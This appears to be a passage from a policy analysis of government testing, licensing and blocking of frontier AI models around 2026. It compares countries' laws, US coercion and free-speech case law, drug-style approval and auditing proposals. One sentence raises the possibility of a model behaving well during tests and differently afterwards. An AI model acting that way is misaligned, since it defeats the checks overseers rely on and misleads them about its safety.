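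Japan set up a testing institute before it passed an AI law, and the law left testing voluntary. Its AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024 and publishes guidance on evaluating models. The AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, directs companies to cooperate with government policy and allows the government to investigate harmful uses of AI and give advice. It contains no fines for AI developers and no approval procedure. This counts slightly against the slippery-slope argument, since Japan could have made its institute a regulator when it wrote the law and did not. But the institute had concentrated on guidance, so Japan had taken a smaller first step than Britain, which gained access to unreleased models.

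Some newer laws require checks before use, although not for frontier models as a group. Vietnam's AI law, which took effect in March 2026, requires an assessment before a high-risk system is used, and an outside body must certify some of these systems. Like the EU's rules for high-risk products, its requirements depend mainly on how a system will be used. Vietnam had no established programme of voluntary frontier testing that could have led to the law. No country has clearly adopted an approval requirement for frontier models in 2025 or 2026, though in June the American government briefly acted as if it had one.

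| Place | Did voluntary government testing come first? | Does the law now require a test or consent? | Did one grow out of the other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Yes, following the Bletchley agreement of November 2023 | No legal duty to test before release; ministers sought wider powers through the cyber bill | No requirement yet; Labour's abandoned plan would have built on the voluntary agreements |
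| European Union | No | Developers must test models with systemic risk; the AI Office can also test them and order a recall, but release needs no consent | No; the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 |
| China | No | Yes, public chatbots need a security assessment and an accepted filing, which works as consent | No; compulsory assessments and filing came first |
| India | No | No; a permission requirement lasted from 1 to 15 March 2024 | No |
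| South Korea | Barely; its institute opened a month before the law passed | Developers of the largest systems must assess risks and report the results; no consent | Little sign of it; an earlier bill dates from 2023 |
| Japan | Its institute came first, but mainly published guidance | No | No |
| Vietnam | No established programme | Assessment before use for high-risk systems, with outside certification for some | No |

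## What would keep testing voluntary, or make a power to block accountable?

Testing stays voluntary only if developers can refuse it without officials using other powers against them. The June order disclaimed licensing but left those powers in place, and courts have barely tested their limits. Most proposals therefore accept that the government will sometimes block a model. They would require it to do so under published rules, for a limited time, and subject to review by a judge. Such rules would have done little to help OpenAI, because it delayed GPT-5.6 after an informal request.

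### Informal control or written rules

Sacks and Lyons wanted officials to stay out of release decisions and leave careless developers to the courts. Declining to write new rules wouldn't be enough to keep officials out, because the Commerce Department could already send is-informed letters. A lasting hands-off policy would need Congress to restrict that power.

When Trump cancelled the May signing, Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that without a written process, officials would improvise. Ball had called that alternative "opaque and essentially lawless". Frazier and Rozenshtein added that large companies might hesitate to use new models if they couldn't tell whether the models were safe.

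What happened next only partly supports their case. Trump signed an order, but officials still improvised ten days later. The framework wasn't ready yet, so it couldn't restrain them. But the finished framework is secret, which removes much of the benefit of having a written process. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) supports their case by arguing that unless the government considers broader safety rules, Commerce may have no tool except private directives to single companies.

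People who want more control have a different objection, which is that developers can opt out. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that a voluntary scheme cannot "bind the developer who would rather not be bound". Such a scheme reaches the companies that cooperate now, but not one that is reckless, answers to a foreign adversary or later changes its mind. The article calls for mandatory review before release of a model's hacking ability, which it considers fairly objective to test because a model either exploits a flaw or doesn't.

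This is a weakness of voluntary testing, but a mandate would only partly fix it. A hostile foreign developer could ignore American law and put its model online for anyone to download. An objective test of a model's abilities also doesn't settle whether to block it. In June, Anthropic and the government agreed that Fable had found real flaws but disagreed about whether the flaws were serious.

### When pressure becomes unlawful

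American officials may try to persuade a company, but they may not use threats to suppress speech. The leading case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for minors and asked them to cooperate. It told them that the police also had the lists and that the commission had a duty to recommend prosecutions. The state's attorney general conceded that several of the publications were not legally obscene. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this "system of informal censorship" was unconstitutional.

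The Court unanimously applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, alleged that New York's insurance regulator had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) explains that such an offer can count as coercion, just as a threat can. The justices decided only that the allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

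Courts often consider four things: the official's words and tone, the official's authority over the company, whether the company perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences. The June request to OpenAI would give a court mixed evidence. Nobody has reported an explicit threat, and OpenAI called its decision voluntary, but the Commerce Department had cut off a competitor's models two weeks earlier. The next developer would have a better case, because Kessler has since said publicly that BIS has tools to use against companies that don't follow the order's pathway.

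Other people might not be able to sue. The plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) alleged that federal officials had coerced social media companies into removing content, but they lost because they could not establish standing, the right to bring the case. A customer who had to wait 13 days for GPT-5.6 might also lack standing.

Proving coercion may not be enough either. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote in *Vullo* that courts should also ask how the coercion violated someone's speech rights. A violation would be easier to show if officials had punished a developer for its opinions. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to break with Anthropic. A lawyer alleging retaliation would certainly quote him, but Hegseth did not issue the controls.

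### Whether a model is speech

Castro and Chilson argued in May that requiring approval could be a prior restraint. That depends on whether a model counts as speech, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software or AI output does. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect courts to protect the training algorithms that engineers write and discuss, and the text that people produce with a model. They do not expect courts to protect the weights, which instruct a machine rather than expressing ideas to a reader.

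One of their main precedents, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, was about export licensing. A researcher challenged a rule that required him to get a licence to share his encryption program. Federal courts sided with him because he used the program's source code to communicate ideas, but the decision does not bind courts today.

The government can rarely ban a publication outright. Under the standard from the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, it must show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 a judge did stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

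Licensing is easier to defend in court. Mark and Scher think courts would probably accept an approval requirement for AI models if it set clear standards, required prompt decisions, let developers go to court, and made the government justify a refusal. A court might not insist on these procedures if it thought the rules were neutral about content. Hacking tests would have a good chance of counting as neutral, because they examine what a model does. A rule against giving instructions for a biological weapon is more clearly about content, so the government would need a compelling reason and a narrow rule. Mark and Scher acknowledge that restrictions on speech rarely pass that test, but they think this one could, because the Supreme Court has upheld limits on speech for national security reasons. However, they favour restricting dangerous AI, and no court has yet ruled on their argument.

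### Whether officials need a new law

Congress has not authorised licensing, which is a more immediate obstacle to it than free speech. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency could decide a question of major economic or political importance. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's own reading of its powers. Mark and Scher conclude that no agency can now license frontier models in general. NIST is not a regulator, and the Defense Production Act is meant to secure supplies, not to restrict releases. Mark and Scher acknowledge that nobody challenged Biden's use of the act in court before Trump revoked Biden's order.

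Export law gave Lutnick another route, but an uncertain one. The deemed-export rule covers the "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States. BIS said in 2016 that potential access is not a release, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes. A Fable user sees the model's answers but not its weights or code. Commerce could reply that a rival can train a copy of the model on those answers, a method called distillation. But the rule exempts object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

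Rozenshtein thinks export law fits the model's weights best, though some dangerous outputs might also count as controlled technology. He thinks Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate to justify barring foreigners from the whole model, and Anthropic disputed that they were. Legion Legaltech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so a judge may never decide the question.

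| Question | Where the law stands |
|---|---|
| May officials threaten a company to suppress protected speech? | Settled: no |
| Was the request to OpenAI a threat of that kind? | Untested |
| Are a model's weights or outputs protected speech? | Untested in the Supreme Court |
| Can an agency create a general licence for AI models without a new law? | Probably not, but untested |
| Is using a model remotely an export? | Untested; earlier BIS guidance suggests not |
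| Could Congress require approval before release? | Probably, with fair procedures, but untested |

### Why drug-style approval fits AI badly

Even if Congress could lawfully create an FDA for AI, the agency might not work. Carpenter and Ezell list conditions that make drug approval manageable. A drug is a stable molecule with an identifiable company behind it. Regulators know when a trial is taking place and which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and large trials let statisticians estimate how often those harms occur. An unapproved drug is hard to sell widely, partly because insurers won't pay for it.

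A frontier model is much less stable. Anthropic added a new classifier to Fable during the June shutdown, and an approval agency would have to decide whether the change made Fable a new product. It would face the same question when customers modify a model, and those customers may lack the expertise or inside information to test the results. Cheaper training could also let many small developers build powerful models, and approval is easier to run with only a few firms to watch.

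Testing is also harder, because nobody can assign a reliable probability to a kind of harm that has never happened, and testers mostly look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with regulators' failure to consider a severe enough fall in house prices when they ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis. A model might also learn to behave well during tests and differently afterwards, a problem drug regulators don't have.

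Enforcement is difficult even for the FDA. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies on drugs the agency approved in 2008, but five years later they had fulfilled only 26 of those promises. American banks are easier to supervise because they report detailed data every quarter and the government employs more than 60,000 examiners. AI regulators could detect some unreported training because the largest models need huge data centres, but they would have much less success abroad.

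Just Security is probably right that hacking comes closest to meeting the conditions for approval, because testers can observe whether an attack works. That solves part of the testing problem, but defining the product and enforcing the rule would still be difficult.

Carpenter and Ezell don't consider these obstacles permanent. Federal drug regulation began in 1906 with a power to remove medicines already on sale. The government began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and requiring proof that they work in 1962. An opponent of licensing could reasonably treat this history as a warning about Commerce's power to recall AI models, though these changes took more than half a century and several crises. Carpenter and Ezell also find no evidence that regulation always moves in one direction.

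### Ball's certified auditors

In his essay *What Should Be Done*, Ball proposes regulating the company instead of each model. Private auditors, certified by the government, would check whether a developer follows its own published safety framework. They would also examine how it uses powerful models internally, especially to build better ones. Different auditors could specialise in hacking, biological risks or automated AI research. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which Ball co-wrote, calls for rigorous outside assessment of leading companies' safety and security practices.

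He argues for auditing companies rather than individual models because developers produce many models, and future ones might change every day or differ for each user. Training also keeps getting more efficient, so a threshold based on computing power soon misses dangerous systems. He prefers private auditors because they could pay more than the government, buy computing power faster and perhaps win the trust of foreign regulators. National security agencies would still test for the threats they understand best.

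A company could write an undemanding framework and pass every audit. Ball accepts this criticism but thinks nobody yet knows how to write an excellent standard, and developers are best placed to try. He expects auditors to learn what works and eventually help write common standards. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that judged a developer too generously would lose its own money when something went wrong.

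Whether Ball's plan avoids licensing depends on what happens to a company without a certificate. He suggests that the government could require the largest developers to be certified, which would be a licence even though private bodies issued it. It could instead offer certified companies some protection from lawsuits, or buy only from them. An uncertified company could then still release its models, but Ball expects that it would struggle to find insurance or large customers, and he wants losing a certificate to be very costly. So his plan could also lead to de facto licensing, though a president would find it harder to control several competing auditors than one department.

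### The proposed safeguards

Published criteria would address Ball's complaint in June that nobody knew what a company had to do to get a model cleared. Officials cleared GPT-5.6 within two weeks, so Ball was too pessimistic in predicting that they would refuse every request until they had a standard. But without criteria, nobody could tell whether officials had treated OpenAI and Anthropic alike. The government could keep its test questions secret and still publish the abilities and safeguard failures that would justify a block.

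But criteria can go out of date quickly. According to Mark and Scher, a major federal rule normally goes through up to 90 days of White House review, 30 to 60 days of public comment, and up to 90 more days of review. That takes up to seven or eight months, not counting drafting. At the pace Chilson described, six models in three months, developers would release about 14 to 16 models in that time. Congress could allow a faster procedure, but outsiders would have less opportunity to object.

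If developers could release a model once a deadline passed, officials couldn't block it by never finishing their review. OpenAI's plan includes such a deadline, but the June order doesn't specify what happens if officials are late. The length of the review also affects how many testers the government needs. If six models arrived every three months, about two would be under test at any time with a 30-day review, and about six with a 90-day review.

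Separating the tester from the enforcer would make it safer for a developer to reveal flaws and harder for an official who wants to block a model to influence the findings. CAISI and BIS are both part of the Commerce Department, so they ultimately answer to the same secretary. The June order also mixes roles. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* objects that an intelligence agency would both assess models and help decide who gets them early. The separation can't be complete, because a tester who finds an urgent danger has to be able to warn somebody with the power to act.

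Requiring officials to explain their decisions in writing would make it harder for them to hide a political motive or treat similar models differently. Just Security's article on the export controls asked Commerce to state publicly what threat it saw, what steps would remove it, and whether other models had the same weakness. Officials could put sensitive details in a classified annex. Congress could also forbid agencies from counting a refusal to be tested against a developer in contract or export decisions. That ban would do more than any other safeguard to keep testing voluntary, and written reasons would make it easier to enforce.

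Court review would let a developer challenge a blocking order that exceeded the law or lacked evidence, but it would help only a company willing to sue officials whose goodwill it may soon need. A time limit on any block would partly solve this problem because, even if nobody went to court, the order would expire unless officials justified renewing it.

Disclosure to Congress would reduce secrecy, including about who gets a model early. According to Tech Policy Press, the June order does not require even an unclassified summary for Congress. The Center for American Progress would allow temporary blocks but require disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to override them. An override would be weak if the president could veto it. Congress would have more control if blocks expired unless it voted to extend them.

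### What would have changed in June 2026

The safeguards would have had quite different effects on Anthropic's 18-day shutdown.

| Safeguard | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Published criteria | Possibly large; officials would have had to show that Fable failed a known standard |
| Deadline for release | None, because Fable was already public |
| Separate tester and enforcer | Small, unless the enforcer needed the tester's finding before acting |
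| Written reasons | Possibly a narrower order |
| Court review | Small, unless a judge gave an emergency ruling |
| Time limit | None at 45 days; at 14 days, the controls would have ended four days sooner |
| Disclosure to Congress | Small; Bloomberg published the letter after four days anyway |

Published criteria would probably have mattered most, because Anthropic's main defence was that other public models could find the same flaws. If the criteria had covered only serious new abilities, officials might have had no grounds to act. Stricter criteria could have required officials to restrict OpenAI's model too, which would have been fairer to Anthropic but worse for the public if the danger was small.

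The letter cited a regulation about military intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia and China, but applied to foreigners everywhere. Written reasons would have exposed this mismatch. But even a narrower order might have shut Fable down, because Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where officials can track physical goods, for example by serial number.

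Another protection, which the FRONTIER Act includes, is to give developers notice and a chance to fix the problem. Anthropic needed about two weeks to build safeguards that satisfied the government. If officials had let Fable stay online during that time, the public would not have lost access, but an attacker could have kept using the jailbreak. Published criteria would have to specify when such a risk is acceptable.

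OpenAI's case is harder, because most of these safeguards apply to a formal order and OpenAI never received one. A 30-day deadline wouldn't have shortened its 13-day delay either. The Center for American Progress wants its protections to apply whatever legal authority officials use, but officials can make a request without using any. Congress could require officials to put any request to delay a model in writing and report it within days. OpenAI might still have agreed to wait, but members of Congress could have asked officials to explain the request during the delay.
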